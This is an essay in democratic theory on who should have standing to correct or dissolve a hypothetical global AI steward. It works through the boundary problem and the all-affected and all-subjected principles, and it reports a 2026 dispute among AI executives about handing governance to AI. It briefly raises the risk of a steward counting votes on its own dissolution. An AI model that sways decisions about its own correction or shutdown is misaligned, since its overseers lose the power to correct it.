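# Who should have a say in correcting a global AI steward: the all-affected and all-subjected principles

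## The steward, the keys and the boundary problem

A global AI steward is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human, that humanity has entrusted with governing some or all of its common affairs, such as the climate, pandemics, the high seas, or the control of the most dangerous weapons. When one decision reaches a great many people, which of them should take part in making it? Democratic theorists have argued about this for decades, and a steward would make the question hard to avoid.

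The question matters only if people can still make decisions about the steward, so we assume that some of them can. A correction is a human decision that pauses the steward or changes its goals, rules or powers. A dissolution is a human decision that ends its rule for good. A key is any share in the practical power to do either, such as a cryptographic code, a seat on a board or physical control of a data centre. A key state is one whose government holds a key, and all others are states without a key.

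Holding a key means having power over the steward, while standing is a justified claim to take part in a decision. A person or a government can have one without the other. A government might hold a key merely because the steward's hardware is on its soil. A farmer in Bangladesh whose river the steward manages might have an excellent claim to a say but no way to press it. Democratic theory is little help in predicting who will end up with the keys, but it is much more useful for working out who has standing.

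### The dispute of November 2026

Executives at the leading AI companies have already argued in public about such a handover. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Rival executives were pushing back. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some Anthropic employees expect humans to hand over authority and think they should in many cases. The argument, by analogy with self-driving cars, is that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, leaving the decision to humans starts to look irrational, or even unethical.

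This part of the story relies on unnamed sources. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills collected, are mixed. He said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he has also said that humans will often want to stay in charge even where they make worse decisions.

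His rivals were blunter. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a New York Times conference the same month that a gradual handover of society's future was a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Amodei replied to Axios within the day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, which he thought the report had conflated. He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but, like Altman, he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, *Amodei says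 he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

A steward falls on the governing side of Amodei's line, so all three men have publicly rejected something close to it, though none was discussing a steward that humans could still correct. Others in the industry expect it anyway. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke in October of a "silent consensus" that AI will take growing control of governing bodies and companies. He urged his audience to reject that consensus. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he added that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

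Nobody in the dispute settled which humans should be in control. Amodei wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", which could mean American elections or a vote in the Indian parliament. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a hostile essay by Lovely (2026), recalls a television interview from September in which Amodei worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He suggested some form of joint oversight by "a combination of democratically elected governments". That is more specific, but it plausibly excludes everyone in China and leaves open what people outside the combination could do if they objected. The position of Altman's company, OpenAI, has the same gap. In the title of its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, "people" could mean every human being, the citizens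 of one country, or a handful of governments.

### Five keys

The running example is a steward that governs everyone on Earth. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold one key each, and any three of them can correct the steward. These five are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, where each can block a substantive resolution alone, but in this example none can block a correction alone. The example is not a forecast, and the threshold of three is arbitrary.

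INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute based on the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion. According to Worldometer, China has 1,413 million people in 2026, the United States 349 million and Russia 143 million. UN projections give the United Kingdom about 70 million and France about 67 million. The five states with keys hold about 2.04 billion people, or a quarter of humanity. The three least populous that could act together are Russia, the United Kingdom and France, with about 280 million people, or 3.4 per cent. India, which has no key, has more than five times as many people as those three combined.

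So even if all five governments agreed, a correction would have the support of the governments of only a quarter of the people the steward rules. Popular support would be lower still, because these shares count all residents, and a government can turn its key without asking them.

A say can take three forms. Voice is the right to be heard, vote is the right to be counted, and veto is the power to block alone. In the illustration, each key works as a vote, so two unwilling governments cannot stop the other three. If the rule required all five to agree, each key would become a veto, and one government could block any correction. People in Indonesia have none of the three. The key states could give them voice without giving up any keys, for instance by requiring a hearing before any correction. Voice would also matter to Indonesians when the key states chose to do nothing, because leaving the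 steward uncorrected is a choice about how it will govern them.

### Who decides who decides

If Indonesians complain, the natural democratic reply is to put the distribution of keys to a vote, but then somebody has to decide who votes. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. In 1983 the American political scientist Frederick Whelan gave this difficulty its usual name, the boundary problem. The problem is how to determine who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) explains how it threatens an infinite regress. The regress applies to a steward as follows.

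1. A vote on whether to correct the steward needs a rule about who may vote.
2. If that rule is to have democratic backing, some group must vote to adopt it.
3. That group needs a membership rule of its own.
4. Either the group adopts its own membership rule, and so assumes the very thing in question, or an earlier group must adopt it, and the argument goes back to step 2.

Some rule about who votes must therefore be set without a vote, because a majority in a referendum can't show that the right people were asked. A referendum among citizens of the five states that hold keys would let a quarter of humanity decide whether the other three quarters get a say. A referendum of all the world's adults looks fairer, and perhaps it is, but it assumes that they are the right electorate, which a defender of the five keys denies.

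The boundary problem predates AI and arises even among sincere democrats. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, by Arrhenius, uses Northern Ireland as an example. An old-style Unionist thinks the whole United Kingdom should decide the province's future. An Irish nationalist regards the United Kingdom's borders as a gerrymander, so he would not accept a referendum held within them as settling the question. Using existing states as the electorate is not neutral either. Arrhenius imagines the American government resuming atmospheric nuclear tests and holding a referendum on the site. Fallout from the Nevada desert would kill Americans, while fallout from a site near the Mexican border would drift over Mexico and kill only Mexicans. Americans vote for the site near the border. If the demos is simply the population of the state, this decision is democratic even though the Mexicans it would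 kill had no vote.

Whelan concluded that the boundary problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory", because democracy is a method by which a group decides and so presupposes the group. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier accepted much the same result and would have let every people define itself. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's reply that, by Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the exclusion of black citizens did not make the American South undemocratic. Five governments that declared themselves the demos for all corrections to the steward would also meet that standard.

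Song argues that Whelan's mistake is to treat democracy as pure procedure, since the circle is vicious only on that view. People adopt democratic procedures for reasons, above all the idea that no person is intrinsically superior to another, and those reasons can bear on who should vote as well as on how. Arrhenius argues that Whelan's claim fails whether democracy is a practical method or an ideal, because either way there are reasons for choosing one electorate over another. If democracy is a practical method for making decisions, it was never meant to determine its own electorate, which should instead follow from whatever ideal led people to choose the method. A utilitarian, for example, would draw the electorate to maximise welfare. If democracy is itself an ideal, it can contain a principle of membership.

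This reply is right but incomplete. It ends the regress by settling the question through argument instead of a vote, and an argument does not need an electorate. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö accepts the reply and also suggests a procedure in which fifteen people, picked at random, choose the founders who will write the constitution. But someone must first decide whom to include in the lottery, and a lottery among Americans will tend to produce different founders from a lottery among all human beings. Tännsjö would answer that the problem is solved once the decision about the demos is morally correct, however it was made, but this again appeals to argument.

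However, a good argument for redistributing the keys would not be enough to make it happen, and this problem is worse for a steward than for an ordinary state. Miller points out that people have redrawn political boundaries in ways that were good for democracy, by secession or by creating new units within a federation. Redistributing the five keys would change the rules of the steward's government, so it would count as a correction, and only the present keyholders can make corrections. Whoever chose the first keyholders would have done so without a democratic mandate from everyone the steward governs, and would also have decided who could ever revise the list.

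### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller argues that the boundary problem involves three variables that have to be settled together, though much of the literature treats it as a single question about who gets to vote. The domain is where and to whom decisions apply, the constituency is who may belong to the deciding body, and the scope is which issues that body may decide. As an example of limited scope, Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and nobody thinks the city undemocratic for that reason. In the ideal case, the three match, so that a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs for an area that they alone inhabit.

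It helps to fill in the variables for the power to correct the steward, not for its daily rule. The domain of a correction is everyone on Earth, since new goals for the steward mean a new government for all its subjects at once. The constituency is the five governments that hold the keys. The scope is as wide as the steward's own remit, whether that is fishing quotas alone or all the world's common affairs. The keyholders may only pause, amend or dissolve the steward, but by amending its goals they can affect any matter it handles.

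The steward's domain, its scope and its set of keyholders are badly mismatched, and on Miller's scheme adding keys is only one way to fix this. The domain could shrink if states without keys were free to leave the steward's jurisdiction. This would not help much with a steward that manages the climate or prevents pandemics, because its decisions would still affect the people who had left. The scope could shrink if keys could pause the steward but never redirect it. Five governments would then have far less power over everyone else, though a pause in the middle of an epidemic could kill a great many people who had no say in it. A steward with a small remit would also need a less inclusive set of keyholders than one with a large remit, or at least those left out would have a weaker complaint. So no one can settle who should share the power of correction without first specifying what the steward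 governs and what a key can do. The five-key illustration is the hardest case because the steward's remit and the keys' powers are both as large as they can be.

### Two answers

Democratic theory has two leading principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone bound or coerced by a decision or a system of rules. Dahl gave early versions of both, the first in 1970 and the second in 1989.

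Both principles concern standing, which is only one of the things one might want for the people a steward governs. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini separates who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. Her simplest example is a university exam. The lecturer who teaches the course sets the exam (who), bearing in mind what the course has covered (how), and should make it neither too easy nor too hard (what). Five scrupulous governments might weigh the interests of every Indonesian before each correction and correct the steward wisely. They would have done well on how and what, but an Indonesian who asked why she had no part in the decision would still be owed an answer.

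The two principles often pick out different people when ordinary states make decisions. In an example from Arrhenius, a nuclear plant on Sweden's south coast, just across the water from Copenhagen, affects the Danes, but they are not subjected to Swedish law on nuclear plants. This gap might close with a steward that governs everyone, since its decisions would affect every person's interests and, it seems, bind every person too. But one could dispute whether a steward really binds people in the sense that matters, and how much of a say people are entitled to when a decision affects their interests.

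## Everyone affected: what the principle says and how far it reaches

The all-affected principle has a distant ancestor in Roman family law. Justinian's sixth-century code contained a rule that lawyers later shortened to *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all must be approved by all". Under this rule, a court had to summon all the joint guardians of a child, or of an adult who could not manage his own affairs, before it could end the guardianship, as Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015) explains. Ending the guardianship required every guardian's agreement, but the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann notes in *Quod Omnes Tangit* (1996) that one guardian's approval was normally enough for the ward's everyday business, because otherwise nobody could safely have traded with him.

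A similar rule for a steward would let some keyholders correct it but require all of them to agree before dissolving it. The Roman rule also shares a drawback with the five keys, since it gave a say to the guardians, who held the power, but not to the ward, whose life the decision would change most. Medieval lawyers extended the maxim to corporate bodies. *Quod omnes tangit debet ab omnibus approbari*, a study of the rule's history, places this step in the High Middle Ages. The lawyers then used the maxim to justify both the people's claim to be represented in early parliaments and the representatives' power to bind them.

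Dahl gave the idea its modern form in 1970. His version, quoted in *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), gives everyone affected by a government's decisions a right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. Three residents of one city might have the same stake in its schools and very different stakes in its zoning, so perhaps they should vote together on schools but not on zoning. He also mentioned a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. People in states without keys could seriously make the same argument about the keyholders' decisions.

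Dahl's wording does not specify whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) think any complete version of the principle has to specify which. The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007 how much depends on this choice.

### A vote on one river

Suppose the steward divides a river's water among 5 million people in the hills, 30 million on the plain and 20 million in the delta. None of the five key states lies on the river. A proposed correction would make the steward send ten more units of water a year to the delta and ten fewer to the plain, and leave the hills' share unchanged. Assume that the change doesn't affect other rivers, and that people on the plain and in the delta vote for whichever option gives them more water.

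On the simplest reading, the people entitled to vote on a decision are those it actually affects, compared with how things stood before. Goodin objected that this is incoherent, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. A 2021 summary of his *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* briefly traces the argument.

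| Who votes | Result | Whose water changes |
|---|---|---|
| The delta alone | Passes | Plain and delta |
| The plain alone | Fails | Nobody's |
| Plain and delta | Fails, 30 million to 20 million | Nobody's |
| Hills, plain and delta | Fails, however the hills vote | Nobody's |

The voters and the people whose water changes are not the same group in any row, or in any of the remaining combinations. Even the electorate that looks right, the plain and the delta together, fails because the plain outvotes the delta and the water stays where it was, which means nobody had a right to vote. The only consistent electorate is an empty one, since nothing changes if nobody votes.

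Giving a vote to everyone the correction will probably affect does not solve the problem either. If all 55 million people vote, the correction will almost certainly fail, so it probably won't affect anyone on the plain, and they lose their claim to vote. Without them, the delta has a majority and the correction is sure to pass. It will then probably affect people on the plain, so they must be let back in, and the correction will probably fail.

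Arrhenius, who defends the principle, thinks the trouble comes from an uncharitable reading of "affected". In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, he says a decision affects you if you would do better under one option than another, whichever wins. Suppose one policy would leave a group ten units worse off and the other would leave it unchanged. The group has ten units at stake even if the second policy wins. On this reading, all 50 million people on the plain and in the delta may vote on the river. The plain still wins, but nobody loses the right to have voted because of the result.

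Nobody in the five key states belongs to this electorate, but three of their governments could redirect the river without a vote from anyone who depends on it.

### Who writes the list of options

Arrhenius's reading works for a fixed list of options, but the electorate changes whenever someone changes the list, even if the river and the complaint from the delta stay the same. If a third option would take the ten units from the hills instead of the plain, another 5 million people have something at stake. If a fourth would take the water from a dam that powers a city of 12 million outside the basin, the electorate rises to 67 million. A fifth option, changing the rule by which the steward divides every river, would add a large part of humanity. Whoever writes the list therefore also chooses the voters, and keyholders who wanted to keep people in the hills from voting could leave the third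 option off.

Goodin's solution, as he restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011), was to include everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The word "probably" causes no problem here, because it refers to whether a given decision would affect someone, not to which decision the voters will make. The Finnish philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so everybody in the world has a potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepts this and thinks that, ideally, everyone in the world would have a vote on everything.

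For a town council this is excessive, since the council could carry out almost none of the options that would affect people in Peru. But keyholders can change any of the steward's goals, so many options that are merely conceivable for a council are practical for them. Often we don't even need to consider remote possibilities to include everyone. Fung and Gray begin with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. He affects people everywhere, so they all count as "affected" in the ordinary sense.

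Arrhenius doesn't take Goodin's last step. He counts only people with something at stake in the choice actually on offer, or else adjusts people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. Either way, most people would have little or no influence over most decisions. That seems the better guide to a vote on the river, provided that keyholders can't shape the list of options as they please. But deciding what may go on the list is also a choice with stakes, so by Arrhenius's own test, everyone whose position depends on that decision should have some influence over it. The two versions therefore disagree sharply about who should have a say in a particular correction, but much less about who should have a say in the rules for making corrections.

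### A vote on dissolution

Suppose the proposal is to dissolve the steward. If the vote passes, the steward's rule ends for everyone it governs, including those in the hills, on the plain and in the delta. They lose whatever it did well, such as holding back floods or stopping epidemics, and escape whatever it did badly. If the vote fails, they stay under its rule. So everyone has something at stake, except perhaps a person whose gains and losses cancel out exactly, and no practical test would identify her. Goodin's possible version also includes everyone, as it does for any decision.

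The actual version still makes the electorate depend on the outcome of the vote, though here that fault is harmless to the question of who should be included. If the dissolution passes, it affects everyone, and if it fails, it strictly affects nobody, because nothing has changed. The probable version likewise includes everyone when dissolution is likely and nobody when it is not. So every version that produces an electorate includes all of humanity, not just the people of five states.

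"Everyone" may also include people who are not yet born, because a dissolution is permanent. Goodin thinks their interests count but they cannot vote, so democracies owe them protection by other means, such as a commissioner with legal powers to complain when a government breaks its duties to future generations. Present majorities would have no right to vote these duties away. Lagerspetz replies that the unborn do not participate through a representative they cannot authorise, even if having one improves the decision. He would leave them out of the principle altogether. On either view, a unanimous vote by living adults would not settle whether a dissolution treated later generations properly.

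### Why distance used to matter

Nearly every real electorate is defined by territory, which may seem strange if effects are what count. Goodin later argued in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that nearness was a good substitute for being affected. People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, on a wider range of matters, more deeply and with more certainty than with distant strangers. They therefore care about what their neighbours do, and standing rules take them less effort than negotiating every dispute afresh. Goodin imagines a country sealed off by nature, something like Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, where the people nearby and the people affected would be the same.

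War, trade and the dumping of farm surpluses have since separated them. Goodin concludes that people abroad should have a vote if a state's laws systematically affect them in those four respects. They might vote only on the kinds of law that affect them in this way, as in a federation.

Nearness to the river is still a decent guide to who needs its water, but not to who can take it away, since a keyholder in Paris can do so as easily as one in Beijing. Frequency is also a poor measure here, because ten years might pass between corrections and a single one could still affect a delta farmer more than her neighbours ever will. Goodin allows for this, observing that one unlikely meeting with an oncologist can matter more than any number of routine encounters.

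### Paying people instead of asking them

Goodin does not expect a worldwide vote on everything. According to the summary of the 2007 article, his fallback is a globally agreed body of law under which outsiders receive compensation when a decision harms their interests. If three key states ordered the steward to take water from the delta, they would have to pay for the lost harvests.

This might work tolerably well for the river, because rice has a price. It would at least make the keyholders think about costs they could otherwise ignore. But the keyholders would still make the decision, and a rich key state could treat the payment as a fee for doing what it wanted. The delta's farmers would also get nothing when the keyholders refuse to act, because a refusal does them no harm measured against the status quo, even though another decision would have brought them ten units.

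Compensation is least suitable when the steward is dissolved. Some losses, such as deaths in an epidemic that the steward would have stopped, can't be compensated. A court that depended on the steward to assess claims and collect payments might well disappear too.

### The rejected suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick offered the best-known counterexample in 1974. Four men propose to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, and anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks that she and the suitors should vote on it.

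Arrhenius agrees. Having a say need not mean having a vote, and the principle can give the woman a veto over her own marriage while leaving the suitors free to try to persuade her. Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) answers that democracy exists to let people govern their own lives, so it cannot license others to choose her husband for her. Goodin likewise thinks that the reasons for counting votes at all rule out voting on some subjects. All three replies limit the principle in roughly the same way, by having it distribute votes only over decisions that individual rights do not already reserve to someone.

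The drawback of this restriction is that someone must first work out what the rights are, because the principle applies only to decisions those rights leave open. Someone who believed in very strong property rights would think few decisions were left open. A government might even argue that a data centre on its soil is its own property, so the rest of the world should have no more say in switching off the steward inside than outsiders have in a marriage.

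That argument should fail. The woman's right protects her control over her own life, while a state that switched off the steward would be removing the government of more than 8 billion people. Warren also denies that states have the kind of autonomy Nozick's example protects, since the moral units of a democracy are individuals. The suitors example is a good reason to limit what the keys can do, whoever holds them, but not to leave them with five states. If a worldwide majority wanted to correct the steward so that it arranged marriages or suppressed a religion, each person affected would need something like the woman's veto.

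### Trivial effects and votes from outside

Most decisions slightly affect a great many people, and it would be absurd to give all of them a vote. For example, a shopper abroad might pay a little more for rice if the delta gets less water. The usual remedy is to set a threshold. Lagerspetz includes people only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. Warren is more specific and counts effects on self-development, the growth of a person's capabilities, and on self-determination, a person's chance to govern her own life and to share in governing with others. Food, shelter, schooling and security meet his test, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. The claim to inclusion then grows with the size of the effect.

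The threshold deals with the shopper, but people will disagree about where it lies and what should count. A religious fundamentalist may be sincerely distressed by what his neighbours do in bed, and excluding him takes an argument about interests, not a measurement of distress. Lagerspetz takes it as obvious that only harms, not benefits, give people a right to participate. Bengtson's *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* (2020) rejects that view and argues that whether benefits count depends on the reasons behind the principle. In the river case, if only harms count and we measure them from the present allocation, the 30 million people on the plain would vote alone on whether the delta gets more water.

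Goodin thinks we need not worry about including too many people, because those with no interest at stake will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the people who care will decide. Lagerspetz tests this on a case where a decision affects a thousand people but a million others can also vote. If Goodin were right, he points out, a large country could annex a small one without reducing the small country's self-government, as long as the small country's people kept their votes. In reality, outsiders vote on prejudice, on mistaken or trivial interests, and on their opinions about how other people should live.

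The claim fails even if outsiders vote at random, because random votes cancel only on average. With a million random voters, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of a thousand votes. If the thousand affected people split 600 to 400, their majority would get its way only about 58 per cent of the time. With five billion random voters, even a village that was unanimous about its own well would get its way only slightly more than half the time.

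If outsiders voted at random on the river, their votes would be very unlikely to overturn the plain's majority of 10 million. But a slight bias among them could. If five billion outsiders split 50.5 to 49.5 percent against the plain, their margin would be 50 million votes, five times the plain's majority. A worldwide vote could therefore deprive local people of control over the river almost as thoroughly as the five keys do. Dissolution doesn't raise this problem, because there are no outsiders and no one's stake is trivial.

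### An ideal that draws no boundaries

Lagerspetz argues more generally that the principle cannot do what people adopted it to do, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. He considers the narrow version, which counts only changes from the status quo, incoherent. He regards Goodin's version as the only coherent one, but it draws no boundaries. A worldwide vote on everything is not feasible, so boundaries are still needed, and they will have to come from something other than the principle.

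Arrhenius's reading weakens the first half of this, because it is coherent and gives different electorates for different choices. But it revives Whelan's and Dahl's worry that every decision would need its own electorate. Arrhenius answers that the principle is an ideal for judging procedures, not a procedure itself, just as a utilitarian can want to maximise welfare without calculating the sum before every act. Actual governments already approximate the ideal to some extent. Dahl thought the principle helped to explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 separate political entities.

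Lagerspetz rejects the comparison. Utilitarians have a single scale, so in theory they can say which of two imperfect rules is closer to the ideal. Affectedness is one of several democratic requirements, and without a way to weigh them, there may be no fact about which arrangement is closest. If all humanity cannot decide something, a state is not necessarily the next best body to decide it, because the reasons against a worldwide vote may also count against a national one.

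The complaint has little force when the decision is about dissolution. "Everyone" is a good answer to the question of who should take part in ending a government of everyone, and nobody has to decide whom to exclude. A worldwide vote may also be more practical than Lagerspetz assumes. A steward that can govern every person on Earth can presumably deliver a ballot to each of them, though letting it count the votes on its own dissolution would be unwise.

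Lagerspetz's point still holds for ordinary corrections. A council of people from the river basin would suit this vote but perhaps not the next one, on fishing or vaccines. The principle gives us no way to decide whether a standing assembly for the whole world would come closer to the ideal than a hundred specialised councils. Lagerspetz would keep only a weaker principle, that people who are significantly affected normally have a right to be heard. People in the delta would then get a hearing before the keyholders made a correction affecting the river, but not a vote.

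### Why being affected should matter

All these objections assume that being affected gives a person some claim to take part. In *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) consider five possible reasons for the principle: it protects people's interests, lets them govern themselves, promotes welfare, keeps relations between people equal, and is fair. They argue that each reason fails, and conclude that we should either withhold belief in the principle or look for a new reason to accept it.

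The first three reasons look weaker under a steward than in a small republic. One vote among five billion hardly protects a delta farmer, and an enforceable right to a minimum supply of water would protect her much better. Such a small share of a decision also doesn't seem to make her self-governing. And if the steward divides water more wisely than voters would, concern for welfare is a reason not to let voters interfere, at least while its decisions remain better than theirs.

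Equal relations look more promising. In the five-key illustration, everyone lives under one authority, but a few governments can rewrite its terms for all the rest. That inequality is plausibly what the delta farmer resents, but it may not support the all-affected principle. Miklosi's *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that where it seems wrong to affect people without giving them a say, inequality can fully explain the wrong without appealing to exclusion.

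Destroying all five keys would end the inequality they create between human beings, since no government would then stand above any other, but it would also leave no human being able to correct the steward. Most people would surely find that worse than the present arrangement. If they are right, the objection to the five keys cannot rest only on inequality between human beings and must also concern the steward's power over all of them.

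## Everyone subjected: whether a steward rules its subjects as a state does

The all-subjected principle concerns this kind of power, because it gives a say to the people whom a decision or system of rules binds or coerces. Supporters like it partly because it seems to leave electorates much as they are. Swedish law mostly doesn't bind or coerce Peruvians, for example, so they get no vote in Sweden. But a steward is not a state and could run much of the world without passing any laws, so whether it subjects anyone depends on what counts as subjection.

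### Coerced, commanded or bound by rules

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, equates subjection with coercion, which can be an act or a threat. A coercive act directly takes away an option someone would otherwise have had, as when a guard holds her back at a border. In a coercive threat, someone announces a future act that will stop her from choosing the option. Both matter because they affect autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh thinks that an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form and pursue projects, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which means that nobody subjects her to their will by coercion or manipulation. Coercion always invades her independence, even if it leaves her plenty of options.

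Coercive power therefore needs a justification. A liberal, as Abizadeh uses the word, asks whether the laws are justifiable in principle to everyone as free and equal people, while a democrat asks whether the people under the laws can take part in making them. Just laws fail the democratic test if they are "simply the edicts of an enlightened autocrat". A steward that governed everyone wisely would be such an autocrat unless its subjects had some part in deciding how it governed them, such as a share in the power to correct it.

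An authority can also subject people by issuing commands that it claims they are obliged to obey. Goodin and Arrhenius start from this legal sense in a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). On their first definition, a person is subject to a law if she is legally answerable for breaking it, however unlikely she is to be prosecuted. Command and coercion can each occur without the other. A highway robber coerces travellers without putting them under any obligation, while Sweden's law against jaywalking obliges pedestrians but carries no fine.

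Ludvig Beckman, a political scientist writing in the same collection, instead defines subjection in terms of rules. The rules must belong to what he calls an institutionalized normative system, which has rules about how people should behave, rules for making, changing and abolishing those rules, and a body with the authority to settle what they require. The system does not need police to enforce its rules. Members of parliament, for example, have a legal duty to follow the legislative procedure, though usually nobody can punish them for neglecting it. The rules also don't all have to be commands, since marriage law tells couples how to marry without ordering them to.

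On this definition, housing associations, trade unions and companies all have law, and Beckman thinks a crew of pirates might too. Etiquette is not law, because nobody decides what it will be, so there is no decision to take part in. He imagines dinner guests who discover that their table manners conflict. If they agree on a procedure for choosing common manners, and on someone to settle disputes, they have created a rudimentary legal system, and the all-subjected principle applies to it.

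So pointing out that a steward is not a state is not enough to dismiss the principle. A critic might still object that only states make law that people cannot escape, since anyone can resign from a tennis club. Beckman answers that the importance of a body's rules does not settle whether democratic principles can apply to it. The objection hardly applies to a steward anyway, because leaving its jurisdiction could be harder than leaving any country.

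### Do borders coerce the people they keep out?

Abizadeh's main argument is that a state can subject people who do not belong to it. People in states without keys might likewise argue that the keyholders subject them.

1. Whoever exercises coercive political power over people owes all of them a democratic justification, including a chance to take part in deciding how to use it.
2. A state's border controls exercise coercive power over foreigners as well as members.
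3. So the state owes foreigners, too, a part in deciding its border controls.

Abizadeh's conclusion is about who decides border policy, so it would permit closed borders if citizens and foreigners chose them together, or together left the choice to each state. No worldwide institution exists in which they could do so, and he concludes that present border regimes lack democratic legitimacy. To support his claim that borders coerce foreigners, he lists what states use there, from police dogs and electric wires to deportation and shooting on sight.

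Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, accepts that border controls may restrict freedom but denies that they coerce. For him, coercion makes someone do a fairly specific thing, while prevention stops her from doing one thing and leaves others open. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she will go with him to any restaurant except a certain Thai one, which removes an option but does not coerce him. As Mendoza (2020) describes this view in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, a state that turns a foreigner away has only stopped her from entering or remaining in that one country. Prevention need not undermine her autonomy, so it gives her no democratic claim unless it leaves her without an adequate range of options.

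Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he eats at a particular restaurant. She is plainly coercing him, even though every other restaurant is still open to him. Miller also describes a Scottish landowner who threatens to shoot anyone who sets foot on his remote island. Most people will never want to land there, so it may seem odd to say that he coerces them all. Abizadeh replies that most people will never want to commit murder either, but the law against murder still threatens them with prison. That law only prevents people from doing something, and if prevention needed no democratic justification, much of the criminal law would need none even towards a state's own citizens.

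This seems decisive wherever a threat of violence backs the prevention, as it does at real borders. *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that defenders of immigration controls picture them in an imaginary world and forget that some people will resist. In the actual world, the United States adopted a policy in 2018 of forcibly taking migrant children from the adults they travelled with. But a steward could come closer to the imaginary world by closing a border with a gate that nobody could climb, without ever threatening or hurting anyone. Miller's distinction would then be harder to dismiss.

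One critic of Abizadeh keeps coercion as the test but narrows it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. This test plausibly excludes a traveller whom a guard turns away once, but it includes everyone who lives under the coercive law of a worldwide steward and has nowhere else to go.

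### Four stewards

The three senses of subjection mostly give the same answer about people living in ordinary states but different answers about stewards, because a steward could govern in ways that a state rarely can. A lawmaking steward writes and enforces laws for the whole world. A treaty steward enforces only the treaties between states. An infrastructure steward runs power grids, dams, ports and payment systems and sets their prices, but never tells anyone what to do. An advisory steward only makes recommendations, but everybody follows them.

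| Steward | Whom it coerces | Whom it commands | Whom its rules bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmaking | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Treaty | Those it polices in member states | Those it orders to comply | Nobody by rules of its own; the treaties bind member states and sometimes their people |
| Infrastructure | Anyone it physically shuts in or out, and perhaps more | Nobody | Nobody |
| Advisory | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless a law makes its advice binding |

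A lawmaking steward subjects everyone, whichever sense of subjection we choose. It threatens everyone through its laws and claims everyone's obedience, and those laws belong to a system with procedures for changing them. A vegetarian in Nairobi may never encounter its rules on deep-sea trawling, but she lives under the rest of its law.

The treaty steward is a harder case, because states made the rules and agreed to the policing. Suppose 120 states adopt a fishing treaty and the steward impounds boats that exceed their quotas. The steward certainly coerces the crews, but it is less obvious that they therefore deserve a say in correcting it. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020), Andrić shows why with two imaginary countries. Bureaucracia has an elaborate traffic code. Lazyland doesn't want to go to the trouble of writing one, so it passes a law adopting Bureaucracia's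 code for its own roads and invites Bureaucracia's police to patrol them. The Bureaucracians then plan a vote on a speed limit. The code binds the Lazylanders, and foreign police coerce them into obeying it, so the all-subjected principle gives them a vote in Bureaucracia.

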